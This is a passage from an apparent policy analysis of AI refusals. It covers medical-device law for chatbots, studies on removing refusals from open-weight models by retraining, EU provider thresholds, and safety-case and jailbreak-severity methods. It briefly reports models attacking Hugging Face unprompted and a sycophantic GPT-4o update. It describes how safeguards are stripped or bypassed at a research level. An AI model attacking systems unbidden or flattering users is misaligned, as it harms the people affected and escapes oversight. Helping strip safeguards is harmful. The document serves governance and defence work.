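Software that gives a doctor one specific instruction also falls outside the exclusion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. For example, it wouldn't enforce them against a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from factors such as blood pressure and smoking, but it would if the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

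None of the four conditions concerns refusals, but an application developer could use refusals to stay within them, by instructing an AI assistant for doctors to refuse requests that involve emergencies or come from patients. The clinic's booking assistant doesn't need this exclusion, because the FDA has a separate one for administrative support of a healthcare facility.

EU law also starts from intended purpose, which the Medical Device Regulation defines by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in its clinical evaluation. According to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, software is a medical device if its maker claims a specific medical function and it gives disease-related advice relevant to diagnosis or therapy. The article adds that chatbots that claim to give patients medical advice are available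 on the EU market, probably illegally.

Article 6(1) of the AI Act builds on this classification. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the listed EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Medical Device Regulation is one of these laws, and it normally puts decision-support software for doctors in at least a moderate-risk class, which generally means an outside assessment. A company that advertises in a brochure that its chatbot suggests treatments can therefore make the chatbot a medical device and, as a result, a high-risk AI system.

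The UK's medicines regulator took a similar approach in MedRegs' *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It considered a general-purpose model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if someone adapts or directs it to a medical purpose.

### Can instructions stop device-like advice?

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Weissman and colleagues instructed two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, to keep to the FDA's criteria for decision support that doesn't count as a device. The models still readily gave device-like advice in a range of scenarios.

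This evidence bears most directly on the question a regulator would ask, because it compares a model's answers with legal criteria instead of a list of topics. But the two models tested, GPT-4 and Llama 3, came out in 2023 and 2024, and newer models follow system prompts much better. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026.

The legal standard has also changed since the study came out, because the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance in January 2026. The FDA now chooses not to enforce the rules when only one option is appropriate, and this might cover some answers that name a single treatment. Emergency advice would still count as device-like.

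The newer tests can't show whether models meet the FDA's criteria, which require finer judgements than keeping to a topic. A model might keep to permitted topics 98% of the time and still break the criteria often. "List the treatment options for this patient's arthritis" and "Tell me which drug to give her now" are on the same topic, but only the first clearly fits the exclusion. A useful replication would give current models both kinds of request, in plain and disguised versions, and report how often the models wrongly refused the permitted ones.

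### Do chatbots still give medical disclaimers?

Unlike a refusal, a disclaimer leaves the user with the answer. If the clinic's assistant tells a patient to double a dose and adds that it isn't a doctor, the disclaimer may make him more careful, but the assistant has still broken the clinic's limit.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released from 2022 to 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

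The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "Please see your doctor" didn't count. The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also varied widely among models in the same year, with Gemini 1.5 Flash at 57.2% in 2024. The researchers used the models' APIs, so the results may not match what people see in the consumer apps.

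Their result for medical images needs more caution. They report an average disclaimer rate of 1.05% for 2025, but their separate figures for that year's four models average about 10%, mostly because Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays. Even using the higher figure, the decline from 19.6% in 2023 is substantial.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* used a broader definition that also counted advice to see a professional, and found a disclaimer or referral in 99% of answers. Chatbots may have largely stopped saying that they aren't doctors while still referring people to one, and for a patient with chest pain the referral is more useful than the disclaimer.

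Disclaimers also depend on the form of the question. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every text answer and in none of its image answers, although each model got only five image questions. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* found that GPT-4o included cautionary statements in 1.3% of its answers about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, with one style of prompt and in around 70% with another.

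*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no linear correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful. Ten cases are few, but the disclaimers don't seem to appear mainly on the dangerous answers, which would have made them valuable as warnings. Users probably shouldn't take a missing disclaimer as a sign that an answer is safe.

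A disclaimer is also weak evidence of a product's purpose. If an app is advertised as able to diagnose rashes, a note under each answer saying that it doesn't give medical advice contradicts the advertising but doesn't cancel it. If a tool is meant to give patients recommendations, adding a warning doesn't bring it under the FDA's exclusion for tools meant for professionals.

### What does a failed instruction prove?

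As with hiring, an unreliable refusal doesn't by itself show that the provider intends the excluded use. Suppose an inspector sends the clinic's booking assistant 1,000 plain medical questions and it answers 50 of them. The instruction fails about 5% of the time on those questions, but the clinic's website, contract and system prompt still describe a booking service.

If the assistant answered only after she had disguised her questions, the result would be even weaker evidence of purpose, because it would show how well the assistant resists manipulation. Accidental failures matter more because ordinary patients will run into them, and the clinic can hardly claim it didn't expect them once it has seen the results.

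The product would gain a medical purpose if the clinic started advertising it as an assistant that "answers your health questions". The case is less clear if the clinic says nothing and leaves the fault in place. The European Commission's view of excluded uses concerns Annex III, and a device regulator could be stricter with a company that profits from a use it claims to exclude.

Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, argue for giving more weight to what products do. They are concerned about chatbots that imitate therapy without regulatory oversight, and cite documented harms, including suicides. Their argument is strongest when a product presents itself as a therapist, with a bedside manner and weekly sessions, but its maker denies any medical purpose in the terms of service. The design is then evidence of what the maker intends.

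The argument is harder to apply to a general chatbot. Almost every capable model can discuss depression or explain a scan, so if that ability alone made a product a medical device, nearly all chatbots would be medical devices. But a regulator that looked only at the stated purpose would miss much of the actual medical use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that people increasingly use general-purpose models for health decisions, although the models' terms exclude clinical decision-making.

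Once a product is a medical device, refusals matter again as a way to control risk. A firm that sells a tool for assessing skin conditions has to manage the risk that the underlying model will also answer questions about chest pain. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that such general capabilities conflict with the established approach to risk management under the Medical Device Regulation, in which a manufacturer defines a device's risks, reduces them and monitors what remains. The firm could present tested refusals of off-topic questions as one of its risk controls, but it would have to show that they work on the questions patients actually ask.

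## What is left of refusals when others can modify the model?

Once other people can download or retrain a model, its refusals are weak evidence that it is low-risk. They still stop people who use the model as released, but anyone who wants dangerous help can train them away, often cheaply and with little loss of ability. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, although people can undo that too. The model developer loses control, and the person who changes the model may be an application developer, a researcher or a criminal.

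### What the model developer gives up

If the clinic with the booking assistant downloads an open-weight model instead of using an API, it runs the model on its own computers and chooses its own filters. The developer can publish a classifier with the parameters, but users can easily disable it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

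The developer also can't see what people ask a downloaded model, so it can't spot an attacker or close an account. It can't withdraw the model either. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't replace every copy of gpt-oss-120b this way, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say gets over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering it, but existing copies would keep working.

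Some companies let customers retrain a closed model on the company's own servers. This can also weaken refusals, and customers can disguise harmful training data to get it past the company's checks. But the company still runs its classifiers, monitors use and can shut the modified model down, so it keeps much more control than if it had published the parameters.

### How refusals fare after retraining

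In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of modification. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. For each model and kind of modification, they searched for the settings that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%.

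That limit matters because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason is of little use to a criminal. Without the limit, one model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. In a preliminary test, two larger models did no better. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after harmful retraining on 64 examples.

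Well-meant retraining also weakened refusals. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 averaged 0.35 after retraining on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious retraining. A clinic that retrains a model on its appointment records could therefore unknowingly make it more willing to answer dangerous questions. The clinic would have to repeat the safety tests afterward, because the developer tested a different version of the model.

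Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also tested whether extra training could remove its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that this training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while largely preserving its abilities. They then trained it further in biology, assuming an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

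On one test that required long answers about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the human experts' score, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned more biology. A regulator who tested only the release version would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

### Can training make refusals permanent?

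Developers have tried to train refusals so that later retraining doesn't remove them. Hossain and colleagues tested several of these methods, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness.

TAR, which simulates attacks during training, did slightly better than most methods. It lowered one Llama model's worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18%. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. The model was still easy to make harmful, and few customers would accept one this inaccurate.

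The results improved when the researchers weakened the attack by limiting the length of the retraining and making only 2% of the data harmful. Under these conditions, another method, Booster, cut one model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. These methods may therefore help against accidental damage or a careless attacker, but a developer that publishes its model's parameters can't control who attacks the model.

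### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't explain how to do it, even after someone removes its refusals. An attacker has to teach it the missing knowledge, which takes more data and computation than removing refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main dataset. A more selective filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on subjects unrelated to biology.

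The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with harmless but related questions. They had to remove many of these because always choosing the longest answer got 46% right on the original test. They then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this retraining for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that had been made safe after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the other defences.

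But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about the abstract well. Adding a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts how the model processes harmful material, largely prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text. An attacker who can find the right papers may need the model less, but the model could still help a novice understand them.

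Smaller experiments suggest that better filters could help more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the figure was about 1/30.

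Filtering can also work alongside refusals. After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and did not refuse other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training. At regular intervals, they trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

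| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents and suppressing knowledge during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

Even after an impressive twentyfold improvement, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. The attack undid every method. The improvement grew with model size, though Glarou and Jaggi caution that this may not hold for much larger models or for truly dangerous knowledge.

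Their filtered model also recovered after far less retraining than O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. But the experiments used different models, subjects and measures. A model may learn to predict medical text fairly quickly and still be unable to answer specialist questions.

Evidence from commercial models is less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the cut. Strict filtering may still work, since halving the data is much milder than removing it. A regulator should therefore ask how much data the company removed and test what the model still knows.

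Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole scientific fields and less well for behaviours such as toxicity. It is unclear how well it would work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering also lets some dangerous material through when documents are mislabelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines the dangerous knowledge to a dedicated part of the model, which the developer can then remove. In its experiments, labelling errors affected this method less than they affected filtering.

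### When does a modifier become the provider?

Under the European Commission's indicative threshold, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses at least a third of the original training compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this threshold today, but it expects the number to grow as companies spend more on modifying models.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. The original developer's secrecy can therefore leave a modifier worse off. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵, but it may fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the developer keeps the training compute secret.

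Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the duties for that class of model. Their technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification.

Now suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The model is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk class. Someone else retrains it on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the calculation is simple:

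- The retraining uses 10 million ÷ 20 trillion = 0.00005% of the original compute, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations.
- The retraining is therefore more than 600,000 times too small to reach the threshold.

The 10 million tokens are an assumption, and probably more than needed, since 64 examples were enough for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The retraining would take about half the computation of the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, which ran for 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, although a model this large would need more chips to fit in memory.

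Even restoring missing knowledge would usually stay below the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, so an attacker could retrain one on about 183 billion before reaching it. That is about 600 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack.

The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the person who removed the refusals as a provider. It could argue that a model that now helps with weapons presents a significantly different systemic risk. But this would be hard to reconcile with its view that refusals don't affect whether a model belongs in the class, because removing them then wouldn't change the risk it assessed in the original model.

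The Commission's reasons for the threshold also suggest that the original provider should account for the removal of refusals before release. The Commission wants large modifications to bring new duties because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the systemic risk. Removing refusals, however, is cheap, common and entirely foreseeable.

When a customer retrains a model through the developer's API, the Commission may treat the developer as the one modifying it, because control over the parameters can be an important factor. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market but another company builds it into a product sold there, the other company becomes the model's provider, even if it did no training.

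### Which other rules still apply?

The developer in the example still has the duties for systemic-risk models, which a free and open-source licence doesn't remove. Under the Code of Practice, the model's refusals count as a safeguard only if they withstand attacks that retrain the model, and current refusals mostly don't. The developer would need other evidence, such as tests showing that even a retrained version can't do serious harm. It could also release the model in stages, starting with limited access, to learn about misuse while it could still change its plans.

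The duties are much lighter below the systemic-risk class. Providers of genuinely open-source models don't have to prepare the Act's technical documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but neither duty concerns dangerous requests. A developer could therefore publish a fairly capable model that never refuses without breaching its duties as a model provider.

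An open-source licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, so a research-only licence does not qualify. However, the Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms may give the developer a legal claim against someone who removes the refusals in order to help criminals, if it can identify that person.

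The modifier has other duties if it builds a product. A firm that turns the retrained model into a hiring tool and sells it under its own name is the provider of a high-risk system, even if it did little retraining. If it sells an image generator, the ban on sexual deepfake systems applies. Criminal law and liability rules still apply, because the guidelines interpret only the AI Act.

### Open image generators and "significant technical modification"

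Under Recital 12 on the deepfake ban, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an image generator's safeguards don't have to withstand "significant technical modification", a term the recital doesn't define.

Borrowing the one-third threshold here would make little sense. Almost no attack would then count as a significant modification, so the provider of an open generator would have to ensure that the model withstands nearly any retraining, which nobody can currently guarantee. A better test is how much skill and work the change takes. By this test, deleting one line that calls a filter is not a significant modification, but collecting data and retraining the model probably is.

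Once someone has retrained the model and put the modified version on a public website, other users only have to download it. The original provider could argue that the modified version is a different system and that whoever published it should be responsible for it. That is reasonable if the publisher is identifiable and offers a usable product. But many publishers aren't identifiable, and a set of parameters without an interface may not count as an AI system.

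On this reading, a provider of an open generator can't rely mainly on a separate filter, because users could remove it in minutes. The provider would need safeguards inside the model, and cleaning the training data looks like the best option. A company that keeps its generator on its own servers can rely much more on filters, even if the model is identical.

The recital is more lenient about what happens after release. Corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, and the recital cites open-source releases as an example. A provider that hears about a new bypass could publish a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove modified copies, but nobody can expect it to repair copies on private computers.

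A provider that gives up control of its model should have to do more before release, when its choices still matter. This would answer the objection that giving up control earns the provider an easier duty. The recital doesn't make this explicit, but an authority could reach the same result by asking which preventive measures are reasonable for a system the provider can't later correct. The danger is foreseeable, since Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

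### The case for open weights

Developers still have a reason to release some models openly, because outside researchers need access to parameters to study how models work and how their safeguards fail. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models only because others had published them. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could test them.

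Open models also make users less dependent on a few companies and governments. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 worldwide, application developers lost access the same evening, while a hospital running a downloaded model would have kept its system.

The risk of a release depends partly on what people can already download. If five open models can explain a laboratory technique equally well, a sixth adds little danger, even if its refusals are easy to remove. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked before the release whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's High capability level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

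OpenAI answered no to both. The retrained model did worse overall than the company's closed model o3, which was below High. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained model with competitors' models that they hadn't retrained, so they probably overstated how much danger the release added. These results are a much better argument for releasing a model than a high refusal rate, because they still hold after someone removes the refusals.

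The weakness of comparing a model only with existing open models is that small increases add up. If each of ten releases is 3% more capable than the best open model before it, every developer can truthfully claim to have added little, yet the tenth release is about 34% more capable than the open model that preceded the first. A developer should therefore also compare its model with a fixed level of danger, as OpenAI did in its first question.

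Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that gap holds, an open model could in 2027 match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity. Refusals and classifiers keep most Astra users from its most dangerous abilities, but an open model with the same abilities would have no comparable protection.

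## How could a regulator measure the risk that refusals remove?

A regulator could estimate how much harm a model would cause with and without refusals, and compare the two. Testers can measure part of this, such as how long an expert needs to get past the safeguards. Other parts, such as how many people would try to build a weapon, are closer to guesswork. The comparison makes sense only while the developer controls access to the model, because anyone can train the refusals out of a downloaded copy.

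### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a model to cause one kind of serious harm, and each would have a 2% chance of succeeding if the model didn't refuse. The expected number of harms is then 1,000 × 2% = 20 a year. If refusals stop 90% of these people from getting help, 100 still get it, and the expected number falls to 2. If someone then posts a jailbreak on a forum and 80% of the original 1,000 can now get help, the expected number rises to 16, even though the company hasn't changed the model.

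These figures ignore what people could do without the model. If 0.5% of them would succeed anyway, using search engines and textbooks, the results look like this:

| Situation | People who get help | Expected harms | Harms the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Unguarded model | 1,000 | 20 | 15 |
| Working refusals | 100 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| After the jailbreak | 800 | 17 | 12 |

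Refusals remove 90% of the harm that the model adds, but total harm falls by only about two-thirds, from 20 to 6.5, so a regulator has to specify which reduction it wants to measure. The harm that the model adds is the fairer measure of the company, because the company has little control over the harm people can do with textbooks.

The number of expected harms in a year also depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. We again leave out the 0.5% and assume that attempts are spread evenly over the year. The total is then about 3.2 if the company blocks the jailbreak after one month, and 9 if it takes six months.

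### Which inputs are hardest to know?

Testers can attack a model themselves to see how well its refusals work, but published tests mostly count attempts, not people. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's chemical or biological safeguards. To turn that chance into the share of people whom refusals stop, such as 90%, a regulator has to assume how often people try and how skilled they are.

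The people who get past the refusals are probably not typical either. Suppose they are the 100 most capable, each with a 10% chance of causing harm, while the other 900 average about 1.1%. Without refusals, the expected number of harms is still 20. With refusals, it falls to 10 instead of 2, so stopping 90% of the people prevents only half of the expected harm.

The number of malicious users is harder to know, since large attacks are rare and most people who consider one never tell anybody. Every result scales with this number, so if there are 3,000 such people instead of 1,000, working refusals leave 6 expected harms instead of 2. The chance of success is also hard to measure, because nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a real weapon. Testers have to rely on harmless substitute tasks and expert judgement.

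People may also switch to another model when one refuses. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, spent about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 but found none for Claude Fable 5 after spending over $14,000, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). If half of the 900 people whom the first model turned away switch to an equally capable model with poor safeguards, they cause 9 expected harms there. The first company's refusals work as well as before, but the public gets much less protection than the company's test results suggest. More generally, security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within an attacker's reach, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

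### From test results to a safety case

A developer can present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do a dangerous task. If the model is able to do it, the developer has to show that mitigations such as refusals prevent misuse.

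The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps. First, the developer turns its policy into a requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, and the developer describes the attackers it has in mind. Second, it lists its safeguards, including those that block answers, those that keep attackers out and those that maintain the others over time. Third, it gathers evidence with outside help. Fourth, it plans regular retests. Fifth, it explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and the institute encourages it to let others criticise the explanation.

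Each developer writes its own requirement, however, so two companies could follow all five steps and accept very different amounts of risk. The guidance also doesn't cover protection against model theft, and a thief with the parameters can remove the refusals.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which has several co-authors from the institute, presents a complete example. An imaginary company has a model that, without safeguards, would give novices real help with causing large-scale harm. The company wants to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a limit.

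Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A paid red team tries to get answers, and the company records how many requests each member gets answered over time. It grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. Constant account bans would make this test slow and erratic, so the company doesn't ban the red team and instead adds a time penalty based on how long another team needed to get around the bans.

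In the 1,000-person calculation, refusals either stop someone or they don't. Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a delay:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time, r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded model, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice who makes 10 requests a day would have a 4% chance of success after 30 days with the unguarded model. If getting those 300 requests past the safeguards takes 60 extra days, the novice doesn't reach a 4% chance until day 90.

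The delay reduces risk because people give up. For example, 40% of novices might keep trying for 30 days, but only 5% for 90. The company estimates the yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the damage from a successful attempt and the average chance of success, taking into account how long people will persist. It then subtracts the harm it would expect without the model.

The company also has to keep the estimate current by testing after release. If it forecasts that the risk will pass the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes a few days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

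### How far can a regulator trust the result?

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That is right for a company deciding what to fix, because it can see which improvement lowers the estimate most. The argument is less convincing for assigning a legal category. Suppose a law put the boundary at 5 expected harms a year. In the earlier example, the AI model would fall below the boundary with 1,000 malicious users and above it with 3,000, so the company would have a reason to argue for 1,000.

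The company could choose cautious values throughout, but Clymer and colleagues warn that this might mean "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. They also expect the method to work less well where there are many routes to harm, because the test requests may miss some of them. This is a serious problem when measuring the risk of cyberattacks.

Parts of the example are out of date. The company in it has to show that its model can raise the risk only by helping novices. The developer of a leading model could hardly claim that about cybersecurity today, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to. The example also cites as evidence a 2025 judgement that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A regulator should ask for new evidence with each model.

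The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one of several ways to make the argument. A developer could instead argue that society has become harder to attack, for instance because defenders have fixed critical infrastructure.

Companies have used parts of this approach. In its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic describes the threat, its plan, the test results and why it considers the safeguards sufficient overall. It also warns that their effectiveness may change. A regulator would also have to check what companies have committed to do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers a method for this. It assesses 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

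### How serious is a particular jailbreak?

The shared jailbreak in the calculation raised the expected harms from 2 to 16, but many jailbreaks do far less. A regulator therefore needs a way to tell them apart. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cyber jailbreaks, with levels from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical". It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The score has four parts:

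- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It is lower if an expert has to pick out the few useful answers from many bad ones.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
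- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if an unreliable jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

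These parts correspond roughly to the inputs of the calculation. Capability gain affects each attacker's chance of success, while ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how many people get help. But the scale adds its scores, whereas expected harm is the product of those inputs, so a regulator could use the scale to decide which jailbreak a company must fix first, but not to calculate residual risk.

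Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that leads a model to find it scores zero, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

A moving baseline makes sense for deciding whether to recall one product, as Anthropic argued over Fable 5, but it can hide a growing danger. As poorly guarded models improve, jailbreaks of well-guarded models score lower, even if attackers can do more damage than before.

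The baseline also favors Anthropic. By the company's own account, weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report on Fable 5, so the bypass would probably have been CJS-0. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most, but is wary of how much influence the company wants over the industry's rules. Having somebody else do the scoring would be a better safeguard against bias. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has first-hand experience of companies judging severity themselves, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that they dispute the severity of what outsiders report and decide alone when to fix it.

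In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*). Its framework has nearly the same four parts, each scored from 0 to 3. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if the model then performs about as well as one without safeguards. The jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign.

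Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the two scales strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's scale. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so a regulator would need another scale for biological weapons.

### Should good refusals earn a lower category?

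The case for giving refusals credit is that rules should follow actual risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one model is expected to cause 2 harms a year and the other 20. A law based on capability puts both in the same category. If the safer model could qualify for a lower category and save its company money on compliance, the other company would have a reason to copy its safeguards. FAR.AI's results suggest that some companies need such a reason.

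Clymer and colleagues provide technical support for this view. In their example, a company argues that its safeguards reduce a dangerous model's risk to about that of a less capable model without safeguards. If the two are equally risky, it seems odd to regulate them differently. But Clymer and colleagues discuss whether a company should release a model, and do not propose that the law reclassify it.

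GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, came closer to a policy proposal in its comments on misuse guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It asked for thresholds that account for both capabilities and adequate mitigations, and for a safety case before release. A regulator could use such thresholds without lowering a model's category, by requiring better mitigations as capabilities grow.

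The main objection is that safeguards can fail after classification, and a lower category may remove the duty to test them. Expected harms for the company in the calculation could then rise from 2 to 16 without anyone being required to detect the increase. The same objection supports the European Commission's position on systemic-risk models.

The law already uses uncertain estimates of capability, as supporters of credit for refusals can point out. But overestimating a model's capability mainly costs the company money, while the public is exposed to harm if the regulator overestimates the safeguards. The lower category would also have to keep the duties to guard against theft.

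### Three ways to give credit

| Design | Category after good tests | When a serious jailbreak spreads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit only in the duties | Stays the same | The company must fix it under duties it already has | Less reward for good safeguards |
| Conditional credit | Falls until the credit expires | The regulator suspends the credit | Depends on fast reporting and good testers |
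| Separate categories for versions | Falls for the guarded version only | The guarded version moves up | Both versions have the same parameters |

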